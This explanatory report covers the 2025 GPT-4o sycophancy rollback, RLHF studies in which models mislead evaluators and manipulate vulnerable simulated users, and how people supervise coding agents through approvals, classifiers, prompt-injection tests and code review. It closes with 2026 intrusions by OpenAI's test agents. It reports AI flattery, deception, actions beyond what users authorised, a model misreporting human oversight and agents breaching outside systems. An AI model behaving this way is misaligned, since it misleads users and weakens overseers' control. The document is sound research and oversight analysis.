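OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail three days later.

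OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

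A shift in weights can do this even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose the main signal scores an accurate answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If the thumbs signal has a tenth of the total weight, the accurate answer leads by 0.21. If it has two-fifths, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and training starts to favor it.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it's unclear how much of the problem the signal caused.

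### Favourable tests and an uneasy team

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of skills and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, and the results suggested that people liked it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update after giving the A/B results more weight than the testers' concerns.

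The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports employees' accounts of the update. Staff called the winning version HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return the next day, but the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found that it prolonged conversations and validated users too readily.

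The sources disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but the employees' account makes the release harder to excuse.

The A/B test was also a weak check because OpenAI judged the model partly by how many thumbs-up clicks it got, after rewarding it for those clicks in training. A sycophantic model should do well on such a test, so a good result couldn't rule out sycophancy.

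### Five days in April

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completes the release, and users soon begin to complain |
| Sunday 27 April | It concludes that the model isn't behaving as intended, and late that night changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | It starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
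| Tuesday 29 April | It publishes its first account |
| Friday 2 May | It publishes its second account |

OpenAI gives no clock times, but the interim fix came between three and four days after the release began, and the previous version was fully back after about five. Restoring it took roughly a fifth of that time. OpenAI spent most of the rest releasing the update, watching how people used it and deciding what to do.

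The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Engineers can edit it without retraining the model, so changing it was a quick remedy. OpenAI says the change reduced much of the harm, but it didn't undo whatever the model had learned in training.

### What the complaints added

User ratings helped cause the fault and then made the update look good in testing, but users' written complaints exposed the fault.

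| | Ratings | Written complaints |
|---|---|---|
| What a user provides | A click on an answer | A description, often with the answer itself |
| How OpenAI used it | To train the model and choose which version to release | To help it decide to withdraw the update |
| What it leaves unclear | Whether the answer was right, and why someone liked it | How common the fault is, and what caused it |

Some of the users who complained had in effect tested the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger.

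These users could check the answer because they already knew what a good one would look like. Someone who sincerely planned to open a strange café would have found it much harder to judge, and might have clicked thumbs-up. Anyone who read a complaint online could also try the same question, which they couldn't do with only a count of clicks.

People who notice a fault often cannot explain it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' posts, found that only about 0.05% of the discussion named RLHF as the main cause of sycophancy. Many users thought the company had deliberately made the chatbot sycophantic to keep people engaged. Others stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. That response protects the user but gives the developer little information unless the user also says why.

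### Evaluators persuaded by wrong answers

Even people paid to check answers can approve more bad ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small language models before and after RLHF. They paid 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long passages, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge short programs. The evaluators didn't know which version they were seeing, and earned more for correct judgements.

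Readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model built for the task and another with a general reward model built from people's votes on a public chatbot-comparison site.

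| Task | Rise in approval after RLHF | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. In the second row, the readers did worse after RLHF than random guessing. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the retrained model, so lack of effort doesn't explain the results.

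After RLHF, the wrong answers contained more persuasive invented evidence and fewer contradictions. For programming, the researchers had rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because their student evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple ones. The retrained model then produced faulty programs that passed every test the students wrote. People who delegate work to coding agents also encounter undetected defects of this kind.

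### A challenge to the 2024 result

The experiment now provides much weaker evidence than it first seemed to. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. In 86–88% of cases, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage at all, so it could reward answers only for how plausible they sounded.

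Repeating the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and complete passages raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When the passages were cut again, accuracy stayed close to chance even with the newer model, so the missing text mattered. The programming setup also had problems, including a tight limit on program length that may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

Wen's team told the critics that the limited information was intentional, since real evaluators also lack time to check everything. Many evaluators do lack that time, but a developer would normally at least give the language model the text it has to answer questions about. The critics reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The original evaluators did approve more wrong answers, but it is now unclear whether ordinary training would produce answers that mislead people so well.

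The rerun also suggests a remedy, because the same general method improved accuracy once the reward model could see the evidence.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. They distinguish paid raters from ordinary users, and say that optimising for users' feedback has already caused the problem in real products. Williams and Carroll had studied that case earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate them and treat the rest properly. Someone who checked 50 users at random would have a 36% chance (0.98^50) of missing all the vulnerable ones. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that such training can produce this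 behaviour but doesn't show how often it does.

Other recent work also points to a gap between approval and truth. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. RLHF also made empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, weasel words and unverified claims more common in a simulated marketplace. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested persuasive ability by telling persuaders which answer to argue for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 steered people to wrong answers more effectively than humans who were paid to succeed.

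### Rating the outcome instead of the answer

One way to get better ratings is to wait until people know how things turned out. In an experiment for *RLHS* (2025), people asked a chatbot for shopping advice, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction. They then learned more about the product and rated their satisfaction again. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74 at first, slightly above the one trained on simulated hindsight, but its score fell significantly after people learned more. On the second rating, the chatbot trained on simulated hindsight scored 3.71, significantly higher than the other.

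Waiting for real outcomes would lengthen the loop delay. A shopper may discover a bad purchase within a week, but someone who follows bad career advice may not find out for years. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but the ratings then depend on how accurate the simulation is.

Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the poem example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' bias and keep flattery at its original 20%. Engineers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would work mathematically but haven't tested it in training.

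### What users can catch

The April episode is good evidence that a company can correct a chatbot quickly. OpenAI runs the model on its own systems and had kept the previous version, so it could restore that version for everyone in about a day. The whole correction took about five days, compared with 56 days for Waymo's school-bus fix.

Users also try things that testers would not think of. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations will miss it 99% of the time, while 100 million conversations will contain about 100 examples. The public noticed the sycophancy almost immediately, although OpenAI's tests had missed it.

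The flattery was easy to notice, though, because it was frequent, often ridiculous, and new enough for people to compare with the model's behavior the week before. Complaints are much less effective at catching harm that develops slowly or feels pleasant.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their lives. Those who got a sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality but were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The other person in the quarrel may be worse off but never rates the conversation. The study measured people's intentions straight afterwards, so it doesn't show how many fewer apologies people made. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 49%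 more often than people did, which suggests the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

Some of the users who praised ChatGPT to OpenAI may have been at risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, before the faulty update, the company's leaders received emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, but OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. It's unclear from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway, but a count of thumbs-up ratings can't reveal this kind of harm.

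Usage figures can be equally misleading. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. A company that measures success by daily visits would count these people as its greatest successes, whether loneliness caused their heavy use or resulted from it.

The rollback restored a version with a milder form of the same fault. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and those updates included the March version that OpenAI had just brought back. The company kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding. Knight Capital's staff had also reverted to earlier code because they assumed it was sound. OpenAI's old version was at least better than its new one, but if the complaints had stopped, OpenAI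 would have learned only that users found the old version tolerable.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It said in its first account that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These changes address the failures it had described, especially the lack of any test for sycophancy. But they are commitments, and neither account includes a measurement of whether sycophancy fell.

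Better evidence comes from outside tests of GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. In October, psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI found significant improvement in simulated crises, though GPT-5 handled feelings of addiction to chatbots less well. Both results concern people in distress more than everyday flattery, and neither shows how much of the improvement came from the new release process, because the models differ in many other ways.

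OpenAI also began to look for harm that users weren't reporting. After GPT-5's release, it estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, but an A/B test with 10,000 users would include only about seven such people. The estimate can't show improvement without a comparable one from before GPT-5's release in August.

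Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A sycophancy test can stop a bad release only if managers are willing to give up some of that growth when a popular model fails the test.

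## How people supervise coding agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and tests software. It also edits files, runs commands and sends data to other computers, so its supervisor has to check what it did as well as what it reported, whereas ChatGPT's users could judge an answer by reading it. Programmers were the first large group to do this kind of checking. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering made up nearly half of agents' actions through the company's interface for outside developers.

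### Where a person can step in

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make an online shop's billing program handle refunds. The agent reads the relevant files, plans the change and edits the code. It runs the program's tests and edits the code again if a test fails. Each of these actions is a tool call. When the agent finishes or needs an answer, it stops and reports to the developer. A turn is the period from her instruction to that stop.

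| | What the developer sees | What she can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | One command, before it runs | Harm from that command |
| Interrupting a turn | The agent's actions so far | Harm from actions it hasn't taken yet |
| Reviewing the result | The changed code, the test results and the agent's summary | Harm from using the code |

A person who approves a coding agent's actions is in the loop, and one who watches the agent and interrupts when there is a reason to is on the loop. A review at the end is too late to stop a command that deletes something, but it may be early enough to catch a bad line of code, which does no harm until somebody runs it.

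Developers also supervise before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them very experienced programmers, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and the interviews date from July and August 2025, so the findings reflect early habits at well-equipped firms.

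### Approving each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked permission before it ran a command or changed a file. The widely reported figure that users approve 93% of these requests comes from Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives no sample size or dates for it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%.

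A high approval rate for commands would be fine if nearly all of them were harmless, and most probably were. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so a developer can compare it with what she wanted, whereas a command may be a long string of file names and options. Users also reject plans simply to ask for better ones, so the gap between the rejection rates for plans and commands doesn't measure attention alone.

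Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 testers, through a research company, to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that checks actions before they run, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic gives two of the figures below, and the other two follow from the totals.

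| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human approver to the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed. They caught six, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder than average for people to spot.

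Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is much steeper than the one Norman Mackworth measured in his clock test, perhaps because each harmless request also gives people practice in clicking "yes". Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest.

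Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no files of their own to lose. A developer protecting her own work might be more careful, but she would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the classifier. Anthropic made auto mode, the setting that uses the classifier, the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to the live systems customers depend on.

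### Giving the approval to another AI

Anthropic's engineering post describes a design in which the agent can read files and edit them inside its project without a check, because the developer can review those edits later. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only "block" or "allow" and leans towards blocking. If it outputs "block", the model evaluates the action again and reasons about it before deciding.

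The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. This makes the check more independent than asking an agent whether its own work is safe. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a circuit breaker returns control to a person.

| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Overeager actions missed, out of 52 |
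|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

An agent's action is overeager when it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage cuts needless blocks from 850 to 40 but misses more real problems. The 17% represents about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented. For example, "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Zhu and Cai's distinction between technically correct actions and authorised ones applies here.

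Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or file, hoping an agent will follow them, a technique called prompt injection. A company that Anthropic commissioned made 720 such attempts, repeating each of 72 scenarios ten times, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, the success rate would be below about 0.4% if the attempts were independent, but the bound is closer to 4% if repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way.

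Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He describes an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second package before running the tests. The second package secretly steals data, but the command would look routine to any approver. He wants more independent tests, and prefers to limit the data and tools an agent can reach. Those limits would protect the developer even when the approver is wrong.

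### Supervisors that can replace an action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI supervisors that could correct another agent as well as stop it. The working agents ran on small AI models and handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far. It could let the action go ahead or replace it with a different one, but only once per run, and it didn't know whether the run would succeed.

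To measure the effect, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment of the intervention. They let the worker continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action, then compared the success rates. The second set of runs shows how often the worker would have recovered without help.

| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Rise in success rate on failing runs | Successful runs in which it intervened |
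|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run but raised the success rate by less than half. Knight Capital's staff had the same difficulty, since repairing a faulty system takes more evidence than stopping it. A supervisor that stops the run and calls a person might therefore prevent more harm than one that attempts a repair, although some bad actions may already have gone through.

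Knowing that a run has failed also makes the mistake easier to find. When Canale and Soulis showed GPT-6.1 Sol the complete failed runs and asked for one correction, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 points when it supervised runs live. During live runs, it tended to step in early and make the worker read a document, but the worker could still make the same mistake afterward. Canale and Soulis found no clear difference for the three other models they compared this way. Companies that choose a supervisor by how well it explains old failures may therefore choose one that supervises live runs poorly.

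Failures were far more common in this test than they would be in a useful system. Suppose one run in 100 will fail, and a supervisor catches every one but also interrupts 12% of good runs, as two of the five did. In 1,000 runs, it would raise ten real alarms and about 119 false ones. The test also covered only honest mistakes in a simulation, so it doesn't show how the supervisors would handle an agent that was trying to evade them.

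### Interrupting a running agent

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more turns.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code approves every action automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Many probably do, but an interruption can also replace a refusal the user would have given at a permission request. If users refuse 3% of requests and each turn has three requests, about 9 in 100 turns would contain a refusal (1 − 0.97³). Turning the requests off removes those refusals, and four more interruptions per 100 turns may not make up for them. These figures come from different periods and the three requests are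 a guess, but they show that interruptions could rise while people intervene less overall.

People often interrupt coding agents for reasons other than correcting them. Anthropic found that users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32% of interruptions. They interrupted in another 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3% of turns.

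The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked. Instead they noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Interrupting the agent didn't always help. When one developer gave an agent new directions, it didn't get back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. These developers mostly gave agents short tasks, which leave less to watch.

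Long turns are harder to keep watching. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have grown. In late September 2025, one turn in 1,000 ran longer than a threshold of just under 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. A developer who leaves for a meeting during such a turn can still interrupt it, but she won't see anything that would give her a reason to.

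The agent can also stop and ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. As with Waymo's remote assistance, the weakness is that the agent requests help only with problems it recognises.

### How often agents do something irreversible

In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's interface for outside developers, 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many agents would never take one and others would take them often. If they were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one (1 − 0.992^100).

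Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls had a person in the loop. This is an upper limit, because Claude made the judgements, and when Anthropic checked some of them against internal data, Claude had often reported human involvement where there was none. Claude, which was also the model Anthropic was studying, decided which actions were irreversible too, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

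Anthropic also couldn't always tell a real action from a test, or see whether somebody reviewed the work later. The data cover only one company's customers, from late 2025 to early 2026. The auto-approval and interruption rates seem to depend less on Claude's judgement, but Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some of the change with experience may reflect people finding the auto-approval setting.

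### Reviewing code that looks right

The developer with the billing program can still catch mistakes before customers receive wrong bills. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch mistakes at this stage. All 36 participants knew at least the basics of the programming language Python.

Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect that the supplied tests missed, and one with a visible defect that they caught. The researchers varied the order between participants. They told participants beforehand that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

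They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had a usable result (39%). After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a reviewer's stated confidence would reveal little about whether she has missed something.

In one task, much like the refund example, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code left out the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance above zero and could trace the fault.

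The researchers followed each check to the point where it stopped. The 43 failures divide as follows.

| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the example or telling the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
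| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Two-thirds of the failures (29 of 43) came from people who never tested a specific requirement. Most had made some extra effort, so telling reviewers to "check carefully" probably wouldn't have helped much. They needed to work out what might be wrong and choose a test that would show it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. The researchers recorded eye movements and heart rates too, but found no reliable sign of a good review in either.

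More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

### How long a warning lasts

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct solution came in between.

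This fits the research on complacency, but the evidence is weak. The second group had only six people, and one more success would have doubled its success rate. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with people fixing 8% of the defects in the hardest and 75% in the easiest, though the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Overall, people did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after a visible failure.

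The effect of feedback about mistakes may have lasted longer. After the first round, the researchers showed participants the results for their first three solutions. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% (10 of 36) to 51% (18 of 35). Participants were no more likely to make an extra check in the second round, but more of their checks produced evidence of the defect, and they interpreted that evidence better. Practice may explain part of the gain, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. In ordinary work, a developer may not hear about a missed defect for months, if at all.

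### Better displays and greater confidence

People might miss fewer errors if agents presented their work more clearly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this idea, each with 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and participants and the agent together got it wrong in ten of 12 attempts.

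One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained two. The log was the agent's report of its actions, so it repeated the agent's mistake.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary and used the findings to build a new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, participants using the new display were moderately faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display.

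Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A clear account of a sensible plan can therefore keep people from noticing a careless step. The third study had only 12 participants, so it can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but companies shouldn't assume that people will catch more errors with a display they like.

### How much code people can review

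Review takes time even when the display is good. Programmers already know what their own code does, but they have to work out what an agent's code does before they can judge it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about reading and approving every line for serious work. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes where the design didn't matter. Reading every line on every project would use up much of the time that agents save.

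The times from the silent-defect experiment give a rough idea of how long supervision takes. They cover both working with the agent and checking its code, and each task was a single function. A developer completing 40 such tasks a day would need 3.9 hours at the average pace of the people who missed the defect, and 7.2 hours at the average pace of those who fixed it.

A modest rise in output can also cause long waits for review. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more pull requests, though these users may differ from others in many ways. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each pull request and is busy 76% of the time, the queueing formula used for Waymo's remote staff gives an average wait of 1.6 hours. With 25% more requests, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and the average wait grows to 9.5 hours. The team can then hire reviewers, slow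 the agents down or check less thoroughly.

Corrections give developers more to review. Developers said that an agent might change unrelated parts of the code when it fixed a problem, so they felt they had to review everything again after each correction.

Developers therefore take shortcuts. Some treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. Both habits save time and often work, but neither would have caught the billing defect. A more useful way to save time is to limit how much needs close review. Small, separately testable changes are easier to understand, and reviewers can check code that handles money or private data when they are most alert.

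### Does supervision wear people out?

Anthropic argues that people can supervise an agent without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. It warns regulators against requiring step-by-step approval, which it says would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. The paid testers in its experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which supports that warning.

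To intervene, people need a way to notice problems as well as a stop button. In the silent-defect experiment, participants could freely change the code but approved most of the faulty solutions because they didn't know anything was wrong. Norbert Wiener's patient, who had sound muscles but no sense of position, had a similar problem. Anthropic says that people need trustworthy information about what agents are doing. Its usage data show how often users interrupt, but not how many problems they miss.

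In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents damages the abilities supervisors need. An agent produces more material than a supervisor can follow, so she checks less and starts to approve by habit. She then gets less practice at the work and becomes worse at judging it. They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train new models on the behaviour of inattentive users. Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this for industrial control rooms in 1983.

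Good evidence supports the decline in attention. The testers' refusal rate fell by more than two-thirds as requests accumulated, and in the silent-defect experiment, one correct solution may have been enough to make people relax.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker, because neither experiment followed people for months. Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that frequent users of AI agents were worse at fixing silent defects, but this is only weak evidence against skill loss, since the study had 36 participants and relied on self-reported habits. One person in their earlier interviews felt their coding skills were "getting rusty". If skill does decline, the damage could be serious, because the advanced programmers did much better.

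Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important moments and help people recall what the agent was doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers and keep their skills in practice. These proposals are compatible with agents asking for permission less often. A person may think about each of three serious questions a day, but probably won't think about each of 100 trivial ones. Researchers could test this by giving developers different numbers of requests on their own projects and counting the harmful actions they miss.

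### Undoing the damage

When supervision fails, the harm depends on which of the agent's actions people can undo. Anthropic's internal log of mistakes by its agents includes deleted branches (separate lines of work in a shared project), an engineer's login token uploaded to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database.

| What the agent did | Possible remedy | What may stay lost |
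|---|---|---|
| Edited a saved file wrongly | Restore the earlier version | Good edits made since then |
| Deleted a shared branch | Upload it again from a colleague's copy | Work that nobody had copied |
| Damaged a live database | Restore a backup | Changes made since the backup |
| Exposed a login token | Cancel the token | Data that somebody has already taken |
| Sent a customer the wrong email | Send a correction | The customer may already have acted on it |

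Programmers have better tools for this than people in most professions. Version control software keeps each saved version of a project, so developers can compare versions and restore earlier ones. It doesn't protect unsaved work, so a command that restores the last saved version can destroy everything written since. Anthropic now gives its classifier the project's current state before such commands, so it can check whether they would discard unsaved changes.

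A backup helps only if people discover the problem while they still have a copy from before it began. If the billing program ignores refunds for a month and the shop keeps backups for seven days, every backup contains wrong balances. The shop has to keep its backups for longer than its loop delay. Backing up more often reduces the number of changes lost in a restore. With one backup every 24 hours, restoring the latest good copy discards an average of 12 hours of changes.

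A staged change goes to a small share of users first, which limits the harm a fault can do before someone undoes the change. Suppose the shop sends 100,000 bills a day and uses the new code for 1% of them. A fault that affects one bill in 1,000 would produce about one wrong bill a day instead of 100. By the rule of three, the shop needs about 3,000 correct bills, or three days, to rule out a fault rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. It also has to compare those bills with the right amounts, because software that only reports whether a bill went out would miss a wrong amount.

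People should verify an undo like any other correction. In their simulation, Canale and Soulis replayed every recorded action and confirmed that each result matched the original exactly. A company can similarly restore a backup to a separate computer and compare it with independent records, such as the bank's list of payments.

Restoration cannot take back information that has left the company. Cancelling an exposed login token stops further use, but staff still have to search the access records to learn whether anyone used it earlier.

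## How long it took to discover the AI agent intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in their systems but did not know whose it was. The intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and OpenAI took about another week to find out. By contrast, a developer who catches a coding agent deleting the wrong files knows which agent did it and how to stop it.

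Three intrusions by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 left enough records to date each step. Attribution here means identifying who was responsible, and containment means ending the intruder's access or closing the way in.

| | OpenAI's package store | Hugging Face | Australia's Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 26 June | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| First observation | 27 June, by OpenAI | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | By 12 August, by OpenAI |
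| Attribution | 27 June | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Containment | 5 July | 13 July at Hugging Face, from 19 July at OpenAI | 15 September |
| Notice | 6 July, to the software's maker | 20 July | 10 September |

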